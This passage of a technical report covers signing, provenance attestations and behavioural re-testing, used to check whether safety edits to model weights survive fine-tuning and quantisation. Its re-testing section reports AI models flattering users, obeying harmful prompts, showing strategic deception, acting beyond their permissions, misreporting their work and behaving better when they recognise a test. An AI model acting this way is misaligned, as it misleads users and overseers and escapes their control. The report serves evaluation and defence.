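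Signing all of a model's files together matters when a safety edit is in only one of them. If the edit is in an image generator's text encoder and someone swaps the original encoder back in, a signature on the U-Net alone still verifies, but a signature on the full manifest doesn't.

### Whose key it is

OMS works with a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority, or a key inside a hardware device. With any of these, the developer usually has to protect one private key for a long time. Anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the developer's name.

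Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids the long-lived key through a procedure described in its *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The developer, or an automated training job, proves its identity through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log whose entries no one can remove. Users can check a proof that the entry is in the log, so they can still verify the model after the certificate has expired.

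An insider who can use the company's identity can still sign a model, and the log only makes the signature visible. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. Someone at the company has to watch the log for such signatures, as the project's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), recommends.

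The user also has to tell the tool which identity to expect. An attacker can tamper with a model and sign it with their own account, and the signature will be valid for that account.

### What verification establishes

A successful check shows that a particular identity or key signed these exact files and that no byte in them has changed since then. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* goes further and claims that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". A signature can't establish that. If a developer mistakenly signs and uploads the unedited model instead of the edited one, the check will still succeed for everyone who downloads it.

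Signing a checkpoint also doesn't involve running the model. Nadaf's edits to saved weights had little effect, but Nadaf could have signed those checkpoints as easily as any others. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells developers to test their models as well.

A signature also protects a model only after it is signed. An attacker can compromise a model by slightly changing its weights or hiding malicious code in the saved file (Google, 2025). If either happens before the developer signs, the signature covers the compromised files. CoSAI wants developers to sign at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. NVIDIA signs its models just before it publishes them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That signature protects a model on its way to the customer,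 but the customer can't use it to check what happened to the model inside NVIDIA.

### New files need new signatures

Every build step that changes the weights writes files with new hashes, so the original model's signature doesn't verify for the changed one. CoSAI says that whoever produces a derived model, by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or another method, must sign it separately.

In the Perplexity case, the developers had evaluated a 16-bit model, but the public service was running an 8-bit copy. A signature on the 16-bit model would have given no evidence about the 8-bit copy.

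A hash also can't measure how much a model has changed. Converting a model to another file format can change every hash without changing any weights. A fine-tuning run that brings refusals back also changes the hashes, so a changed hash doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out what happened to an edit requires comparing the weights themselves, for instance with the recovery ratio and the reversal fraction.

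If one company signs a base model and another signs a LoRA adapter for it, both signatures can be valid, but neither covers the merged weights W + cBA. The signatures also don't show which scaling factor c the person merging them used, or whether a projection edit came before the merge. Whoever merges the two has to sign the result and record its inputs. A service that keeps the adapter separate and applies it while the model runs never writes a merged file, so it needs a signed statement that names both sets of files and the scaling factor.

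### Attestations that link parent and child

An attestation is a signed statement about a file identified by its hash. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain hash (integrity), that someone made it by a certain process from certain inputs (provenance), and that it has some property, such as a score on a test (property). An OMS signature by itself is only an integrity claim. Linking a child model to its parent requires a provenance claim.

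SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built, and its provenance format can describe a model too. The main fields are:

| SLSA field | Meaning | For a projection edit |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The output, identified by hash | The edited checkpoint |
| `buildType` | The kind of process | "Projection edit, version 1" |
| `externalParameters` | Settings chosen by whoever requested the build | Strength, list of matrices, output precision |
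| `resolvedDependencies` | The inputs, identified by hash where possible | Parent checkpoint, direction file, editing code |
| `builder` | The platform that ran the build and recorded it | The company's editing server |

SLSA describes `resolvedDependencies` as an unordered collection, so a developer can't record the order of several steps in a model's development by listing them there. Each step needs its own attestation that includes the parent model's hash among the inputs, so that the links between attestations show the order. The format has no special field for a parent model, so the build type's definition has to specify how to mark which input is the parent.

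SLSA also requires only a best effort at listing inputs, even at its third build level, so an attestation can follow the rules and still omit the parent. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 paper on quantised models, finds a similar gap: SLSA has general fields that could hold the details of a quantisation, but quantisation needs a profile that makes those fields mandatory and specifies what goes in them. Projection edits also need a profile of this kind.

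Someone also has to act on the attestations. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks a model before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment, then allows it, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. The gate would set aside any model without trustworthy provenance. The design is sensible, but this is a position paper, and they have not yet reported any tests of the gate. They also accept that checks on files and signatures can't rule out a subtle backdoor in the weights.

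### A record for one build

In this example, a company downloads a base model, fine-tunes it, projects a direction out of the weights and then quantises the result to 4 bits. Labels such as a4 and b7 stand for hashes. For a model with several files, CoSAI suggests computing a single root hash from the manifest, and an attestation can use that hash.

| Field | Fine-tuning | Projection edit | Quantisation |
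|---|---|---|---|
| Output | b7 | c2 | d9 |
| Parent | a4 (base model) | b7 | c2 |
| Other inputs | Dataset e1, training code e2 | Direction file f1, editing code f2 | Quantisation code g1 |
| Settings | All parameters, learning rate, steps, random seed | Full projection, all writing matrices and embeddings, saved in BF16 | Plain rounding, 4 bits, groups of 128 weights |
| Builder | Training cluster | Editing server | Release server |

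The direction file needs its own attestation, because measuring a direction produces a file and therefore counts as a build. The record for f1 would list the fine-tuned model, b7, and the prompts as inputs. If it listed the base model, a4, instead of b7, the customer could tell that the company had edited the fine-tuned model with the base model's direction.

A customer who receives the 4-bit model hashes it and gets d9. The customer looks up the attestation for d9 and checks that its signer is one they accept for that builder. The attestation lists quantisation as the step and c2 as the parent. The attestation for c2 describes the edit and lists b7 as the parent, and the one for b7 describes the fine-tuning and lists a4, the base model, which its publisher should have signed.

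Suppose that someone at the company edits the base model first and fine-tunes it afterwards. The edit turns a4 into h3, fine-tuning turns h3 into i5, and quantisation turns i5 into j8. If the company ships j8 with the old attestations, the check fails because none of them has j8 as its output. If it ships j8 with accurate new attestations, all the signatures are valid and the hashes match. The customer will notice the changed order only by comparing the steps with an expected order. For this build, the rule would be that the quantised model's parent must be the output of a projection edit, and the parent of that output must be the output of fine-tuning. The parent of j8 is i5, which is the output of fine-tuning, so j8 fails.

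The harder case is a false record, in which the company swaps the steps but the attestations describe the order it had planned. SLSA isn't designed to detect this, because it assumes the user trusts the builder to run the build faithfully and record it truthfully. A record from an automated system that hashes its actual inputs is better evidence than a form that an engineer fills in afterwards, but either can be wrong.

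An auditor who has both checkpoints can check the edit more directly. For every edited matrix, the parent's weights minus the child's should equal d d^T W, apart from rounding. If the model was fine-tuned between the two checkpoints, the difference will also include the training update.

With only one checkpoint, the auditor can measure how much output along d is left. If training followed the edit, the remainder is d^T U, which in Glass and colleagues' runs was typically less than one per cent of the original strength. Rounding to BF16 leaves about 0.15 per cent, so the auditor may be able to tell the two apart. This would not be possible after 4-bit quantisation, because the rounding noise along d is then about 14 per cent, by the estimate in the last section. The published d9 is therefore not enough, and the auditor needs c2.

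*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain, from the training data to signatures on individual answers. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, not an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed. It records quantisation in more detail than SLSA requires, including hashes of the source weights and the quantisation tool, and the rounding error in each layer. But it has no record type for editing, merging or fine-tuning an existing model, so it would need additions to cover the build above.

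Sharif suggests rejecting quantised models whose rounding errors are unusually large. This may catch some tampering, but it can't show that an edit survived. In his example record, the largest error in one layer is 0.0012. Rounding could undo an edit's 0.001 change to a weight in that layer without causing an error larger than that.

### Why intermediate checkpoints have to be kept

Rerunning training with the same data, code and random seed often fails to reproduce the same intermediate files, so those files are needed even when the record is complete.

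The reason is that computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) - 1000 gives 0, because 1000.4 rounds to 1000. Adding the same numbers as (1000 - 1000) + 0.4 gives 0.4. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and how it combines the partial sums can depend on the hardware and software. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes an auditable training run, therefore distinguishes a run that gives the same result every time on one machine from one that also gives it bit for bit on different hardware.

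These differences begin in the last digit, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different final model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites another experiment in which the same image network, trained several times under identical settings, ended up with substantially different weights. Higher numerical precision reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

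Developers can make training repeat exactly if they design their systems for it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made their whole training system deterministic, and that a software library called RepDL keeps training identical across machines. Exact repetition can reduce speed, though, and one set of fixed-order routines for running models lost about 20 per cent of its throughput on matrix multiplication. Most developers can't assume that their fine-tuning will repeat exactly unless they have tested it.

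If the company in the example loses b7 and repeats the fine-tuning, it will probably get a slightly different checkpoint with a different hash, which the old attestations don't cover. The direction in f1 may fit the new checkpoint less well, and any test results for c2 or d9 describe models that the company can no longer rebuild. The signature on b7 is no longer useful, because the company has no copy of b7 to check against it.

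The other two steps are easier to repeat. Someone with b7, the direction and the same software can recompute the projection. Quantising by plain rounding is even simpler to repeat, but methods such as GPTQ also need the original calibration text. Even with the same inputs and software, a different order of additions in the projection could flip the last bit of a few weights and change the hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* considers verifying the quantised file by deriving it again, with builds inside trusted hardware as the alternative where that isn't possible.

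The edit and the rounding are irreversible, so nobody can recover b7 from c2, or c2 from d9. A company that stores only one intermediate checkpoint should therefore keep the fine-tuned one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 16-bit checkpoint takes about 140 gigabytes, which costs little to store compared with the cost of training the model. SLSA discourages developers from listing every intermediate file as a by-product of a build, but it makes an exception for files that, like a fine-tuned checkpoint, are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce.

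### Adoption up to late 2026

NVIDIA reports that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signing. It started before the signing software reached version 1.0, which *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced on 4 April. Sigstore's list of users dates NVIDIA's adoption to July 2025. The adoption may have been announced after signing began, but neither organisation explains the difference.

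Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, got as far as a prototype that signs a model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity (OpenSSF, *Case Study*, 2025). This would make signing almost effortless and help users tell a company's real account from an imitation. But the signature would identify the uploader, who may not have trained or edited the model. The case study counts Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, although it describes the work as an experiment.

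*How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by the contributor ralphbean, proposes a common way to store signatures and attestations next to a model. All the attestations would be in one file, and each organisation that handles the model could add to it. For example, a quality team could add its test results. At the time of the proposal, Hugging Face, the largest public source of open-weight models, did not sign the models it hosted, though developers can upload their own signatures there.

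The software is still limited. Sigstore released version 1.1.1 of the signing package in October 2025 and classified it as alpha, despite the earlier 1.0 label. The package can sign a list of files and hashes, but support for model cards was still only planned, and a separate project handled provenance. This puts the package at the first of CoSAI's three maturity levels, basic integrity. The second level links the signatures of models and their dependencies, and the third adds structured attestations that an organisation can check automatically against its own rules.

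Nobody seems to have published a count of how many models on the public hubs carry a signature in 2026. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* includes a census of published models in GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models, but it measures whether they record how they were quantised. The paper still treats a required record of quantisation as something that has to be built. A developer who wants customers to be able to check whether a model was edited before or after it was quantised therefore has to define most of the record, and customers need to know what to look for in it.

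## Testing again after each build step

A model needs another test after every step that changes its weights, because test results for one checkpoint may not hold for a checkpoint built from it. A record of the build steps can't replace these tests, since only running the model shows how it behaves. A badly chosen test can miss a change that millions of users notice within days, and a test with 100 prompts will usually not detect that a small failure rate has doubled.

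### Two updates that went wrong and one that OpenAI cancelled

Developers' accounts of three releases show how re-testing works in practice. None of these releases involved a projection edit, so the accounts don't show how long edits last.

OpenAI develops its updates by trying out many small training changes separately, then combining them in one model and testing that model before launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this process failed in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of response that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes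 weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not describe retraining the model with one change left out at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users seemed to like it.

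The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward came from the same kind of signal. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both the test and the reward.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday, and by Sunday it knew the update had a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's text, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results are good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, also promises changes to training.

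Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that early versions obeyed clearly harmful system prompts, according to the system card, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. In one test, the model was told to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. The early versions complied in almost every case, while the final version complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

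While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anyone comparing a list of the training inputs with the plan would have noticed the omission. But Anthropic doesn't think the missing dataset was the only cause, and it needed several changes to training to fix the behaviour, so checking the inputs would not have replaced testing the model.

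Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of the model and found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even internally. Anthropic attributes most of the deception to the same obedience to system prompts, which it had not yet fixed. Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relies on its own audits of similar scenarios to conclude that the final model behaves roughly like other models already in use. That conclusion may well be right, but repeating Apollo's tests would have provided much better evidence.

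OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done.

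Jain also said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations. One may be a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the predecessor never did this, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48 per cent of the time.

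GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Training for persistence may therefore have caused the overreach, but OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. Inaccurate reporting had contributed to the decision to scrap GPT-6.1, but a decline in this area evidently doesn't block a release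 by itself. Someone still has to decide how bad a test result must be to stop a release.

OpenAI also adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals after noticing that the model had become easier to jailbreak. If that adjustment changed the weights, it was another build step, and any earlier test needed repeating.

### What to include in a re-test

Suppose a developer projects a flattery direction out of a model, fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and quantises it. The re-test has to start with flattery, using prompts the developer did not use to find the direction. Anthropic's sycophancy test is a good template. In that test, an automated tester states a controversial view and asks for the model's opinion, then rewinds the conversation, states the opposite view and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

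The format of the questions also affects the results, as the TAR model's free-text answers showed. A developer should test in the format that customers will use and in a few others.

The next tests cover nearby behaviours that the edit or the training could have damaged. A model that no longer flatters might contradict users who are right. ROSI made fine-tuned models refuse more harmless requests, and an update made GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent but worse at respecting limits. That update would have looked like a plain improvement if OpenAI had tested only whether the model gave up early.

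General ability needs its own test, mainly to help interpret the others. A broken model that produces nonsense would pass the flattery test because it doesn't flatter anyone. But a good general score can't replace the other tests, because the MMLU score didn't change when the fact edits disappeared.

The developer also needs an unedited control that goes through the same fine-tuning and quantisation. Say that the original model flatters in 40 per cent of its answers, the edited model in 10 per cent, and the edited model after the later steps in 25 per cent. Half of the edit's effect seems to have gone:

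P = (40 - 25) / (40 - 10) = 0.5

If the control flatters 55 per cent of the time, the edit still removes 30 points, as it did at first, and the customer-service data raised the rate. If the control flatters 25 per cent of the time, the edit no longer does anything. The edited model flatters customers 25 per cent of the time in both cases, so the control doesn't affect whether the model is good enough to release. The developer can use the control to decide whether to change the training data or redo the edit.

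All of these tests have to run on the exact file that the developer will ship, which was not the case in Perplexity's evaluation, and the results should include the tested file's hash. The tests also need to use the same system prompt and generation settings as the shipped model, because these can change behaviour without changing any weights, as OpenAI's Sunday-night fix for GPT-4o did.

Test material can leak into the training data. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4's pre-training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its own experiments on deceptive models. Early versions sometimes responded as if the fictional company in those transcripts were real. Anthropic trained most of this behaviour away, but it could no longer trust tests based on that experiment. It now adds a marker string to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out. The simplest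 precaution for a re-test after fine-tuning is to keep some prompts private and search the new training data for the others.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, an automated classifier flagged possible signs of this in 5 of 414 transcripts from Claude Opus 4, and in 18 from Claude Sonnet 4. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a build step makes a model better at spotting tests, its failure rate in testing can drop while its behaviour in real use stays the same or gets worse. Test prompts that closely resemble real use reduce this risk.

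### Why checking the weights is not enough

Measuring the edited matrices is much quicker than testing behaviour, and the result has no sampling error. But the edit can stay in the weights while the behaviour comes back, as it did in Glass and colleagues' refusal experiments. A developer can therefore reject a build on a weight check alone, but needs behavioural tests to approve one. If a full-precision model writes along d at nearly its original strength, the developer has probably shipped the wrong file or merged an adapter after the edit, and there is no point running hundreds of prompts before looking into that. After 4-bit quantisation, rounding noise along d makes even a failed check hard to interpret.

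Behavioural tests can also miss a behaviour that has returned, because they cover only the prompts someone thought to include and the behaviour may return on only some inputs. When a test does find that the behaviour has returned, the developer can use weight measurements to decide whether to look for an alternative pathway.

### How many prompts a re-test needs

Glass and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful requests, which was more than enough to detect the large change they found after supervised fine-tuning but would not have been enough to detect a small one.

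Suppose that a model's failure rate rises from 6 to 12 per cent after a build step, and that the developer tests each version on 100 different prompts. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one random set of prompts to another, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.040

The rise of 0.06 is about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for calling a difference real. That threshold gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. A test of this size would detect the doubling only about one time in three.

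Developers often aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that the test detects a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. The number of prompts for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06² ≈ 353

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80 per cent power. Halving the change that the test has to detect, from six points to three, would roughly quadruple the number if the failure rates themselves stayed about the same.

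This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. 350 prompts might instead consist of 70 requests in five wordings each. If the results for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 350 prompts provide only as much information as about 117 independent ones, since 350 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 117.

Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because some prompts are harder than others and pairing removes that source of variation. Only the prompts on which the two models differ then count. Let b be the share of prompts that newly fail after the build step and c the share that stop failing. The rise is b - c, and the approximate number of prompts becomes

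n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c - (b - c)²) / (b - c)²

| Newly fail (b) | Stop failing (c) | Rise | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% | 6 points | about 125 |
| 8% | 2% | 6 points | about 210 |
| 11.3% | 5.3% | 6 points | about 350 |

The bottom row gives the figure expected if the two models' failures were unrelated, in which case pairing has no benefit. A checkpoint and its parent usually fail on many of the same prompts, so the true figure should be lower. The developer can estimate b and c from a small pilot.

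Testing the same prompts before and after a build step can make even 100 prompts informative. If six prompts newly fail and none stop failing, the failure rate rises six points, and the probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. If ten newly fail and four stop failing, the rise is also six points, but the probability is 18 per cent.

A test that finds no change doesn't prove that the edit survived. If the model fails on 6 of 100 prompts before a build step and 6 of a different 100 after it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about -6.6 to +6.6 percentage points, so the failure rate might still have doubled. With 350 prompts in each set and the same failure rates, the interval shrinks to about 3.5 points either way. A developer who wants to claim that the edit survived should decide in advance what rise would be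 acceptable and run enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

Detecting rare failures takes far more testing. If a model never fails in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials. The same limit applies when a test of whether an agent stays within its permissions finds no violations.

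Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests and a 5 per cent false alarm rate on each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The developer should name the edited behaviour as the main test before looking at any results, and repeat any surprising result from the other tests on fresh prompts.

These figures apply to one file and don't cover variation between training runs. They are enough for deciding whether to ship that file, but a claim that a type of fine-tuning preserves an edit needs several runs with different random seeds.

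### Full suites and short ones

Running prompts is a minor part of the cost of a re-test. Generating 350 answers of 500 tokens each, or 175,000 tokens in total, takes minutes on suitable hardware. Expert testers, outside evaluators and long trials of agents cost far more and can delay a release by weeks. The control may also be expensive because it requires a second training run.

It makes sense to run a short test suite after every step and the full suite on the model file that will be released. The short suite would include a few hundred prompts for each behaviour the developer has edited so far, some prompts for nearby behaviours, a brief general test and a weight check. The full suite adds jailbreak attempts, long conversations, agent tasks, tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by people.

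| Build step | Re-test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File conversion | Compare the weights and run a few prompts | If all the weights and settings match, behaviour should too |
| Projection or fact edit | Short suite, covering all earlier edits and unlearning | LoRA fact edits brought back unlearned knowledge |
| Quantisation | Short suite with a control, or the full suite if this is the file to ship | Rounding restored unlearned text and censored topics |
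| Fine-tuning or merging | Short suite, with a control if affordable; the full suite before release | New data can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change |
| New system prompt | Short suite | It can change behaviour with the weights untouched |

Testing after each build step helps a developer find which step caused a failure. Customers never see the intermediate checkpoints, so the developer could instead test only the final model and search the earlier checkpoints if it fails. If a ten-step build fails at the end and the developer has kept every checkpoint, testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the range usually finds the first bad checkpoint in three or four tests. If failures are rare, this could take fewer tests overall than testing after every step. The search works less well when a behaviour disappears and comes back. Earlier steps may also have contributed to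 the problem before the first bad checkpoint, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o.

A projection or a round of quantisation needs almost no computation but can change behaviour a great deal, so saving the full suite for steps that use a lot of computation could miss large changes. The version of Anthropic's safety policy in force in 2025, which has since been rewritten, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. It defined this as at least four times the effective computing power, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The rule made sense for dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with computation, but would be a bad guide to when edits need retesting.

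OpenAI publishes broad results even for small updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an October update, has sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and whether the models obey restrictions. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mostly the same topics for GPT-6.1 Terra. For the larger November release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities.

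### Who has to re-test a modified model

Few rules require anyone to check whether a particular edit survived. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the main indication of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation.

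A projection edit uses far less compute than the threshold, however much it changes the model's behaviour. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Projecting a direction out of the weights takes at most about four operations per weight, or 3 × 10¹¹ in total. Removing the model's refusals this way would therefore take less than a trillionth of the threshold compute.

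The original provider's duties continue when it modifies its own model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to running lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, and a new full assessment when a change, such as further training, undermines their earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This resembles the division between short and full suites, but the commitments concern large-scale risks and probably don't cover a faded edit against flattery.

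California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law leaves these large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. It does not require any developer to re-test specific behaviours.

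The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance that fits this problem better. Its Generative AI Profile (2024) suggests reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning and sets no minimum for how much computation the fine-tuning must use.

Companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers can enforce checks. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its Azure OpenAI service screened the training data for harmful content and tested the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it. That test could catch a model that no longer refused harmful requests, but it wouldn't detect the loss of a corrected fact or the return of flattery, because Microsoft doesn't know which edits the customer cares about. Such checks also don't cover open-weight models that people modify on their own machines.
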